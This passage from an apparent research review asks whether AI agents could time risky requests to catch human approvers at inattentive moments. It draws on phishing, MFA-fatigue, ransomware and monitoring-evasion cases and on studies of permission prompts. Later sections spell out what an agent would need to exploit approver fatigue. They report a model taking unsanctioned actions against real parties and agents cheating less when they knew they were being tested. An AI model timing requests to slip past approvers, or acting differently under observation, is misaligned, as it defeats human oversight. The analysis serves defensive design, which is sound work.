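The study's estimates do not support its introduction's use of Friday afternoon as an example of strategic timing. Adding the day and hour effects for all staff puts a Friday afternoon email 2.9 points below a Monday morning one. This sum assumes that the effect of the day does not depend on the hour, which a test with only 12 emails and ten features cannot properly check.

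The results conflict on which day is worst, and tiredness does not easily explain them, since it would normally cause more mistakes in the afternoon than in the morning. They probably reflect when people read email more than when they are careless. At an approval gate, the agent waits for an answer, so only the approver's carefulness matters, and time-of-day figures for phishing barely measure that. The differences between staff groups are more relevant, because an adversary who timed requests to nurses by the best hour for doctors would gain almost nothing. Even a sound average would therefore be a poor basis for timing a request to one particular approver.

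### When phishers send their messages

Phishers mostly write to people during office hours. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) studied about 81,000 suspicious emails that customers of a large European financial company reported in 2018. Most had arrived on working days between nine and five, with the largest number between nine and eleven in the morning. These times come from the original emails rather than the customers' reports, but customers may be more likely to notice and report a fake that arrives while they are working.

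Phishers would send more messages at night if they were trying to catch people half asleep. They may instead want their messages to look credible, since banks normally write to customers during the day. Van der Heijden and Allodi also point out that the pattern matches email marketing services' advice on when to send newsletters. A phisher who follows that advice is choosing the time deliberately, but to get the message read rather than to exploit a weak moment.

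Phishers may also time their emails well without any strategy. They may keep office hours themselves or use bulk-mailing tools with default schedules. They could also find good hours by trial and error, repeating whatever brought the most clicks. Training could similarly favour well-timed requests from an AI agent. Send times alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Phishers also don't much need precise timing, because sending more messages takes little effort. In the German hospital, each email had a 6.5% chance of getting a login attempt within 12 hours, so 69 emails gave a 99% chance of at least one. If sending at a worse hour cut the chance per email by a fifth, 86 emails would give the same 99% chance. An agent with a single approver cannot make up for bad timing by trying 17 more people, so timing matters more to it when refusals have serious consequences for it.

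Phishing is more common near holidays, according to a study cited in the review *SoK*. Holidays distract people, but they also bring parcels, travel bookings and charity appeals that a fake can imitate. *SoK* also cites a study in which staff at American hospitals clicked on phishing less in spring and summer than in autumn, but cautions that differences in how much phishing people received could explain that result.

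### Ransomware at night and at weekends

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. By the time intruders start the encryption, they usually control enough of the network that they don't need anyone's cooperation. Unlike phishing, which fails if nobody responds, ransomware works best when nobody does, because staff can only hinder the attack by noticing it and disconnecting machines.

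The security company FireEye reported in *They Come in the Night* (2020) that intruders began encrypting data outside the victim's working hours in 76% of the cases it had investigated between 2017 and 2019. Those hours, which FireEye defined as weekends and weekdays before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m., make up 70% of the week, so intruders who picked a moment at random would have produced nearly the same figure. Weekends accounted for 27% of the attacks and 29% of the hours, so the slight excess came entirely from weekday nights and early mornings.

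Comparing attack times with random moments may be too demanding a test, since most people do not work around the clock. If ransomware crews kept their victims' office hours, as phishers appear to, far fewer than 76% of attacks would fall outside them. But some crews work several time zones away. In winter, 10 a.m. in Moscow is 2 a.m. in New York, so an intruder working ordinary hours in Moscow can attack a New York company at night. To tell whether crews choose these hours deliberately or simply live in a different time zone, researchers would need to compare crews in different places or check whether attacks shift when the victims' holidays do.

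In August 2021, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of serious ransomware attacks on holidays and weekends, when offices are normally closed. They cited attacks around Mother's Day, Memorial Day and the Fourth of July that year. These attacks fit the idea that attackers look for days with few staff, but three prominent examples chosen after the event cannot show how often attacks fall on such days.

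Intruders have time to choose when to encrypt. In three quarters of FireEye's cases, at least three days passed between the first sign of the intrusion and the start of the encryption. Intruders spend some of that time exploring the network and stealing data, but one who is ready on Thursday loses little by waiting until Saturday, unless someone discovers them first.

If an action can't run until someone approves it, an adversary loses the main advantage of acting when the office is empty. Staffing still affects how much harm a mistaken approval causes. If a user approves a destructive command just before leaving on Friday, the damage may continue until Monday. This raises the adversary's gain in the deterrence condition, even if the user checks the command as carefully as ever.

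### Repeated login prompts

Many organisations ask staff to confirm a login by tapping "approve" on a phone. An intruder who already has someone's password can trigger these prompts repeatedly, hoping the person eventually gives in. Of the attacks on people that security researchers have documented, this is the closest to an attack on an AI approval gate, because the target has to allow or refuse a specific request.

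Uber described such a case in a public statement after a breach in September 2022. An intruder tried several times to log in to a contractor's account, and each attempt sent the contractor a prompt. The contractor did not approve the prompts at first, but eventually accepted one. Uber believed that the intruder was connected to Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that broke into several large technology companies in 2021 and 2022. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found in *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group's members repeatedly succeeded with simple methods against well-resourced companies.

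In terms of signal detection theory, low sensitivity is an unlikely explanation for these approvals, because people who have not tried to log in have excellent evidence that an unexpected prompt is illegitimate. But each refusal may bring another interruption, while approving seems to offer a way to end them. This raises people's criterion for refusing, even if they still suspect something is wrong. Some people may also approve by reflex or mistake, and deceptive messages sent alongside the prompts can make the requests seem legitimate.

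An intruder who keeps sending login prompts can succeed without any skill in timing, as can an agent that keeps asking after a refusal. Even someone with a 97% chance of refusing each prompt, independently of the others, has a 78% chance of approving at least one of 50. The intruder does not need to know when the person is tired, because the prompts themselves make a mistake more likely. This is why login systems increasingly limit repeated prompts or ask for more than a tap.

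There is nevertheless some direct evidence that intruders considered the time of day. In March 2022, Ars Technica published a chat message attributed to a Lapsus$ member, who argued that employees would be more likely to give in if the requests came while they were trying to sleep. The message shows that at least one person close to these attacks recommended adversarial timing and gave a reason for it, which send times alone could not show. It does not show that night-time requests worked better, or that the Uber intruder used them for that reason. Public accounts concentrate on successful breaches, so nobody can calculate how often people refused at different hours.

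A user who starts an AI agent expects it to ask for things, so an unexpected request is not suspicious in itself. That makes a harmful request harder to recognise than an intruder's login prompt. But the user can see that the same agent keeps asking and can stop it, whereas the contractor could not stop a stranger from trying to log in.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

When adversaries know in advance when they will be monitored, researchers can compare their behaviour on monitored and unmonitored days. The economist Eric Zou did this for American air pollution in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). Many official monitors sample airborne particles only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. Zou used daily satellite images to estimate pollution on the days when the monitors were off.

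The air was about 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. This small difference is persuasive because the monitoring followed a six-day cycle. Traffic, factory shifts and weekends follow a seven-day week, so over time the monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week. Weather does not follow a six-day cycle either. It is therefore hard to explain why pollution would rise and fall with the monitoring except as a response to it.

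The evidence for deliberate timing is therefore much better than in the phishing data, but it is less clear who was responsible. The difference between monitored and unmonitored days was larger when pollution was high and an area was at greater risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. These warnings ask residents to drive less and businesses to cut emissions, and many who respond may not know the monitoring schedule. Satellite data for a whole area cannot show whether particular factories also held back their emissions until the monitor was off.

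The monitors recorded each sampled day accurately, but the sampled days were not typical. An organisation that audits an AI agent on a predictable schedule could likewise get correct audits but too favourable an average, because the agent behaves differently on the days between. The remedy is to audit continuously or at unpredictable times, since more accurate audits would not help. The pollution study also shows that this kind of timing can arise from an institution's ordinary incentives, without any one adversary directing it.

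### Bad news on Fridays

Companies can partly choose when to announce their results, and a popular theory holds that they release bad news on Fridays because investors are thinking about the weekend. Aswath Damodaran's *The Weekend Effect in Information Releases* (1989) found that Friday announcements were more likely than others to report falling earnings or dividends.

Investors also seem to react more slowly to earnings announced on a Friday, missing part of the news at first and catching up later. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet, 2009) found that the initial share price response to Friday announcements was 15% smaller than on other weekdays, and the delayed response was 70% larger. Trading volume around Friday announcements was also 8% lower.

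That interpretation assumes that companies announcing on Fridays are otherwise similar to the rest. Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko found in *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (2016) that these companies also get a weaker reaction when they announce on other days, so the muted response may come from the type of company rather than the day.

The evidence that the timing is deliberate is weaker here than in the pollution study. Bad results may take longer to prepare, because auditors ask more questions and lawyers check the wording, and this could push announcements towards the end of the week. Managers may also choose Fridays because they believe investors pay less attention then. If they are wrong, the timing is deliberate but gains the company nothing. An adversary's timing is therefore evidence of what the adversary believes about the checker, but testing that belief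 requires measuring the checker separately.

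## Studies of people approving AI actions

Few researchers have measured how well people check an AI agent's requests, and most of their studies date from 2026. The most informative design is to show people a harmful request at a random point in real work and record their answer. One large experiment comes close to this design. Usage logs, surveys and code-review records cover more ordinary work, but they rarely show which requests were harmful.

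### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic published that experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing that an automatic classifier would review actions by default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

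Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both. Requiring approval from both would have raised detection from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

The comparison counts only correct blocks, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the reviewers or the classifier in this experiment. The classifier probably was not blocking indiscriminately, because Anthropic had reported in March that an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions.

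Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the classifier, and used the experiment to justify a change to the product, which is a good reason to want an independent replication. But even if the testers' true refusal rate were three times the measured rate, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

It is harder to know how far the 13.6% applies to people doing their own work. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and a tester who read the command may have reasonably approved it because the environment was disposable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of 107 software practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated often take extra care. The testers' expertise is also unclear, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text of its post and developers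 in its chart.

### From 17% to 5%

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests the later commands were not harder to recognise.

Waiting would raise an adversary's chance of approval from 83% to 95%. This is a modest improvement for an adversary who loses nothing when refused, because most attempts would already succeed at the start. It matters more to an adversary with something to lose. By the deterrence condition from inspection games, a 17% chance of refusal deters anyone whose loss would be at least five times the gain, while a 5% chance deters only those whose loss would be at least 19 times the gain. Even the 17% refusal rate at the start is below the 20% floor that Turan assumed for a completely exhausted reviewer.

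Describing the fall with signal detection theory requires a false-alarm rate. Real users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, so suppose testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session. Then d′ = z(0.17) − z(0.03) = −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93, and c = 1.42. At least three changes could have produced the later rate of 5%.

| Testers' state | d′ | c | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless prompts refused |
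|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 0.93 | 1.42 | 17% | 3% |
| Later, if sensitivity fell | 0.24 | 1.76 | 5% | 3% |
| Later, if the criterion rose | 0.93 | 2.11 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Later, if testers read fewer prompts | 0.93 when reading | 1.42 when reading | 5% | 0.9% |

The starting value of d′ depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate of 3%. If testers refused only 1% of harmless prompts, d′ would start at 1.37. But d′ falls by 0.69 whatever the false-alarm rate is, as long as that rate stays constant.

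The published figures are compatible with all three explanations. If the vendor kept the testers' answers to harmless prompts, those answers could help distinguish between the explanations. Out of 5,000 harmless prompts late in sessions, testers would be expected to refuse about 150 if they had lost sensitivity, 25 if they had raised their criterion for refusing, and 44 if they were reading less.

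Lost sensitivity seems the least likely of the three explanations. A d′ of 0.24 would mean that testers could barely tell a clearly dangerous command from a routine one, which is hard to believe if they read the commands. Many testers may have approved commands without reading them even at the start. If a tester who reads a clearly dangerous command refuses it 80% of the time, the observed rates imply that about one in five testers read it early in a session and one in 16 later.

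The fall may also have little to do with changes in individual testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random. If it was not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been those who clicked fastest. Random placement would remove that problem but would not separate the effects of habituation from those of tiredness.

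The late group's size is also unknown. If no group refused more often than the earliest one, the overall average of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 testers. A 5% refusal rate among 300 testers is clearly below 17%, but among only 40 it would mean two refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

### A shorter test with more to refuse

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

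One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. They averaged about eight seconds per action.

Several differences from the Anthropic experiment could explain the higher refusal rate. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, and they made only 18 decisions. Overreach was also common, at 39% of actions, and laboratory volunteers miss far fewer targets when targets are common. However, the actions were mostly mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the refusal rate for overreach rises to 68%.

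In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left people to decide on the other ten, seven of which were overreach. These people refused 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the first group, though chance could easily explain the difference. Seeing fewer prompts, with a higher share of overreach, did not make people noticeably stricter, perhaps because the short session gave them little time to tire or to learn how common overreach was.

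A third group set rules in advance, and most chose to have the assistant ask them each time. Before the session, participants had judged examples of the actions. When the assistant later asked to take actions they had said it should never take, they approved 24 of 56 requests. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the context. Yan presented the actions in two orders so that overreach would not cluster at the end, but did not report whether refusals changed during the session.

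### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. The company does not explain the difference. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed better commands, or the two figures may cover different users.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without thinking. The tester experiment is much better evidence for that, because careful users would also approve nearly everything when harmful requests are rare.

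The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may read plans more carefully than permission prompts, because a plan arrives before the work begins, when the user is probably still thinking about the task, while a prompt often interrupts something else. But revising a plan is also a normal part of working with an agent. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described going back and forth with the agent over its design before letting it write code. Measuring whether people catch more harm in plans than in commands would require plans already known to be harmful, and the published rejection rate does not come from such a test.

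Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies automatic approval as a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed. Timing a request gives an adversary no advantage if nobody will check it. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see.

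### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

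Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Automatic review was optional at the time, and the people who switched it on may have had more experience or done different kinds of work. Manual sessions can also include commands that a user's standing rules allowed without a prompt, whereas automatic mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have involved no human decision at the time.

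Using only flagged sessions is also a problem because the safety system may flag the two kinds of session at different rates. Suppose it flags one manual session in 1,000 and one automatic session in 300, perhaps because automatic sessions run longer. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 80 of every million automatic ones, reversing the order. The opposite difference in flagging would make manual approval look even worse. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates needed to settle this. The comparison also doesn't show when in a session the harm occurred, so it provides little evidence about timing.

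### What developers say about their own checking

In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Only 20% kept logs of the agent's actions or audited them, so many of the others would have trouble finding a bad approval later.

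Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, and the association remained. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals for six of the seven types of action. The survey cannot show what caused these differences, but it does not support the idea that awareness of the danger is enough to keep people attentive.

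*Let the Agent Do It?* adds detail on when attention drops. Its researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

| How practitioners described their checking | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
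| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

One interviewee stopped caring about permission requests after seeing many similar ones. Another often approved with little thought when rushing to finish something, and a third would skip reading the generated code with three hours left to deliver some work. Deadlines are at least partly predictable, unlike wandering thoughts, so hurry may create recurring periods of weak review.

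Most practitioners say that they save their attention for risky requests. If they do, their average approval rate understates how carefully they check those requests. The tester experiment gives reason to doubt their account, because testers approved 86% of its clearly dangerous commands. Testers may behave differently from practitioners protecting their own files, but people are also poor judges of their own attention. An approver must notice that a request is risky before checking it more carefully, and someone clicking through familiar prompts may not notice.

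Developers differ in how closely they watch an agent while it works. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the same large technology company. These developers, however, seldom followed an agent's actions as they happened, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. They set limits on the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the results. They usually noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct or skimmed the agent's summary instead of reading the changes. How careful they were depended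 on the project. One developer approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent run freely on a prototype.

### Code review over several months

Code review records show what people did rather than what they remember doing. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase, that AI agents submitted to popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

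| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

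Reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' pull requests also did not get smaller. Both findings are still compatible with better AI code.

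In a further analysis, approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the date. This is evidence that updates to the agents were not the main cause. But half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience grew as the months passed, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who direct the agents may also learn to give better instructions, which would improve the code as they gained experience.

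Yu and colleagues consider the fall in comments the best sign of habituation, because a reviewer who had come to trust the agent could still have inspected its code as closely as before. But reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Automated reviewers might also be raising some of the problems first. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the reviewed pull requests from agents had reviews only from other automated agents, and 8% had reviews only from humans.

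*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This does not suggest that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. However, the extra rounds may reflect more careful reviewers or worse code, so they do not settle how attentive the reviewers were.

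If habituation explains the rise in approvals, it is a different problem from people being less alert at certain hours. The change took place over weeks or months, and a night's sleep would not reverse it. An adversary would gain most by acting after a long record of acceptable work, whatever the time of day.

### Attention after a visible mistake

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown code quality by planting faults in a laboratory experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite containing a defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

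Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They checked beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, including most of those they didn't fix. In only 35 cases did this checking produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't realize what the evidence meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in place. Asking approvers how confident they are would therefore be a poor way to find out when they are likely to miss a defect.

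Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a mistake makes people suspicious and that a single success can reassure them. But only six people saw the second sequence, and some defects were much easier to find than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, and they treat the result as suggestive.

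Performance also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their earlier solutions had done. They checked about equally often in both rounds, but more of their later checks were relevant to the task. If tiredness were the only factor, performance would have fallen, but practice and feedback could both have helped. A longer session therefore does not always mean worse checking, particularly when people learn about their mistakes, although they usually don't get that feedback at an ordinary permission prompt.

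### Time of day

No published study appears to examine how people's approvals of AI actions vary by the hour of the day. Anthropic reported refusals according to the number of earlier prompts, and Yu and colleagues reported them according to the number of earlier reviews. The argument that people check AI actions less well at certain hours therefore relies on sleep research and studies of other kinds of checking.

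The review records include the time of each decision, so decisions could be analyzed by hour for reviewers whose time zone is known. This would give only limited evidence about adversarial timing, because an agent can choose when to ask but can't control the approver's state at the moment of decision unless the approver answers at once. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, so an agent that submits code at four in the morning may get a decision from someone who has since slept. Permission prompts offer a better test because users often answer them straight away, although a prompt that arrives while the user is asleep also waits.

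## Whether an AI agent could choose its moment

Approvers refuse fewer dangerous commands after many prompts and probably check less well when short of sleep. To exploit this deliberately, an agent would need to know the time or the approver's schedule, have some sign of the approver's attention, be free to decide when it sends a request, be able to wait, and have an aim that the approver would refuse.

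An agent can partly make up for not knowing an approver's schedule by observing signs of attention, and vice versa. For example, if it can tell when the approver has stopped reading, it does not need to know the time. A designer who wants to keep the agent uninformed therefore has to remove both sources of information. Removing any one of the other conditions would be enough to prevent deliberate timing.

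### Knowing the time

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to look up the time or infer it from text. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested whether agents use the date once they have it. They took a conversation about a booking, such as a medical check-up, moved a simulated clock past the appointment and had the user ask how to plan the evening. The agents reliably looked up the date, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, yet many still told the user to prepare for it. The error disappeared when the researchers stated explicitly that the date had passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) similarly found that agents neglected elapsed time when deciding whether to use a tool.

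Su and colleagues tested five Chinese models. An agent that doesn't notice that an appointment has expired seems unlikely to plan around somebody's sleep, but some leading American agents manage time well. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents were told how long to work on each task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%.

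Hiding the time from an agent is difficult because file dates, logs and command outputs all contain it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed such cues from records of finished runs, the agents' estimates of how long the runs had taken were typically off by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Removing the cues would therefore make an agent's sense of time less accurate but not eliminate it. Withholding the approver's calendar, time zone and shift rota is easier, and most coding agents don't need them, though a personal assistant that manages appointments needs some of this information.

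An agent could choose its moment without a clock by counting the prompts in its own record, since approvers refuse less often as prompts accumulate. A designer can make this count less useful by returning the same bare confirmation whether a person, a standing rule or an automatic check allowed the action.

### Signs of attention

Researchers have long tried to predict from phone use when people will respond to a message. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2020) describes an earlier study of a vocabulary app, in which three measures helped predict whether a person would engage with the app: the number of phone unlocks in the last five minutes, the time since the last unlock and the number of recent notifications. *Practical Processing of Mobile Sensor Data for Continual Deep Learning Predictions* (2017) used phone sensors to predict whether someone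 would click or dismiss a notification within ten minutes. *Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time* (2022) added mood and physiological signals.

These studies predict whether and how quickly people respond, not how carefully they read. A bored person might open a message at once and study it, or dismiss it to get back to a game. Click counts in phishing studies have the same limitation. The phone research makes it plausible that software could infer when an approver is available, but not that it could infer when the approver is careless.

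A coding agent normally cannot see when an approver unlocks their phone, but it may see how long they take to answer. A slow answer may come from someone reading closely or from someone who was out of the room. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, users' attention often moved elsewhere while the agent worked, and one user described giving it a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result. A very fast answer to a long command is more informative, because the approver cannot have read it all.

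Organisations have good reasons to collect this information themselves. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review time falls while approval rates stay constant, or fails to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest that an adaptive agent could assess the user's behaviour and adjust its own to avoid overloading the user. That would give a misaligned agent the information it needs to choose its moment. A separate program can instead measure the approver's fatigue and prompt a break without passing the measurement to the agent.

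### Choosing when to ask, and waiting

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the harness can impose approval checkpoints. The model cannot skip these checkpoints, but it usually still chooses the order of its steps, and therefore when a risky step comes up for approval. A user can limit this freedom by approving an ordered plan, if the harness checks that the agent follows the order. The harness can also control when approval requests reach the user.

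Agents can clearly wait. *AgentTime* included requests to work for as long as 60 hours. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish, and in 74 it re-checked earlier work. The agent had instructions to fill the time, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that sleeping is not evidence of evading a monitor. But they also cite a public investigation of agents that tried to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.

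A time limit on sessions gives an agent less opportunity to wait, but it also interrupts legitimate long tasks. An alarm for idle agents would be less effective, because an agent can pass the time by rechecking its work, which may also be useful.

Some agents could create a weak moment instead of waiting for one. Turan contrasts a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, where a harmful request can arrive after hundreds of routine approvals. An agent that influences how many prompts it causes also influences the approver's workload, so limiting the number of prompts matters even when the agent cannot wait.

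### An aim the approver would refuse

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tentatively attributes the model's faulty justifications to a drive to complete its assigned task.

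That explanation matters for timing because an agent can benefit from a distracted approver without having a secret long-term goal. An overeager agent normally has no reason to prefer a distracted approver, but an agent that treats refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task does have one. Designers have no reliable way to prove that a model lacks such aims. They can limit what an agent with those aims could do by giving it only the permissions its task requires, and they can keep untrusted text from giving it an attacker's aims.

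Any test for these aims is harder to interpret if the agent knows it is being watched. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their success rate, but telling them what the evaluation measured did. In a small forum experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour. The two findings are compatible because that sentence also hints at what the test is for. An agent that recognises a test of timing might therefore behave well during the test but differently in real work.

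### Timing learned from approvals

A system can also learn good timing without any of this planning. An app might send notifications at varied hours, record which ones people tap, and then send more at the hours that did best. It will settle on the times when its users are most receptive, although nothing in the software represents boredom or tiredness. A developer who trains an agent on approved requests could produce the same effect.

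Suppose an agent's doubtful requests fall equally early and late in sessions, and approvers allow 83% of the early ones and 95% of the late ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. If the developer trains each new version to imitate only the approved requests, each round of training multiplies the odds that a doubtful request comes late by 0.95/0.83, or about 1.14. The share of doubtful requests that come late would rise from 50% to 53% after one round and 79% after ten.

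Training would delay harmless requests much less. If their approval rate rises only from 97% to 99.5% during a session, ten rounds of training would put 56% of them late in the session. If the model can time the two kinds of request differently, training would mostly postpone those that an alert person would refuse.

Real training also includes pressures against delaying requests. Developers reward agents for finishing quickly, and a late refusal can waste hours of work. Many training tasks use automatic tests with no human approver. No published study appears to have measured whether training on approvals changes when agents make requests, so the size of any effect is unknown.

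A developer could remove the advantage of asking late in a session by scoring each approval against the usual approval rate at that point. That rate has to come from similar requests, because an average made up mostly of harmless ones would subtract only 2.5 of the 12 percentage points that a doubtful request gains by coming late. Rewarding the result of a later audit instead of the approval avoids this problem, but audits take more work.

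### What logs could show

Because risky steps often come at the end of a task, auditors have to adjust for workload when they read the logs. Suppose the last hour of an eight-hour session contains 30% of all deletions and deployments, and an audit finds 40 harmful requests of these types. Given that workload, about 12 of them should fall in the last hour, compared with 5 if they were spread evenly over the session. Finding 12 there would therefore not be suspicious. Finding 20 would be much harder to explain, since chance would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

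The audit has to sample approved requests as well as refused ones. If harmful requests are spread evenly over an eight-hour shift, and an approver refuses 84% of them in the first seven hours and 50% in the last, the last hour contains 12.5% of the harmful requests but only 8% of those refused. An organisation that studied only refusals would see the last hour as safer than it is, and could miss the pattern it was looking for.

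Logs would be more useful if they recorded when each step became possible as well as when the agent requested it. Unexplained delays before harmful requests, but not before similar harmless ones, would suggest that the agent was choosing its moment. The agent's written reasoning may not show whether it was, because agents do not always act on what they write. Su and colleagues found agents that noted a date had passed and then ignored it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

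A stronger test would replace the approver with a rested colleague at random points in long sessions, because the possible explanations predict different results when that happens. The six-day monitoring cycle similarly separated pollution from the working week.

| Explanation | Timing of harmful requests | After a rested approver takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Matches similar harmless requests | No change |
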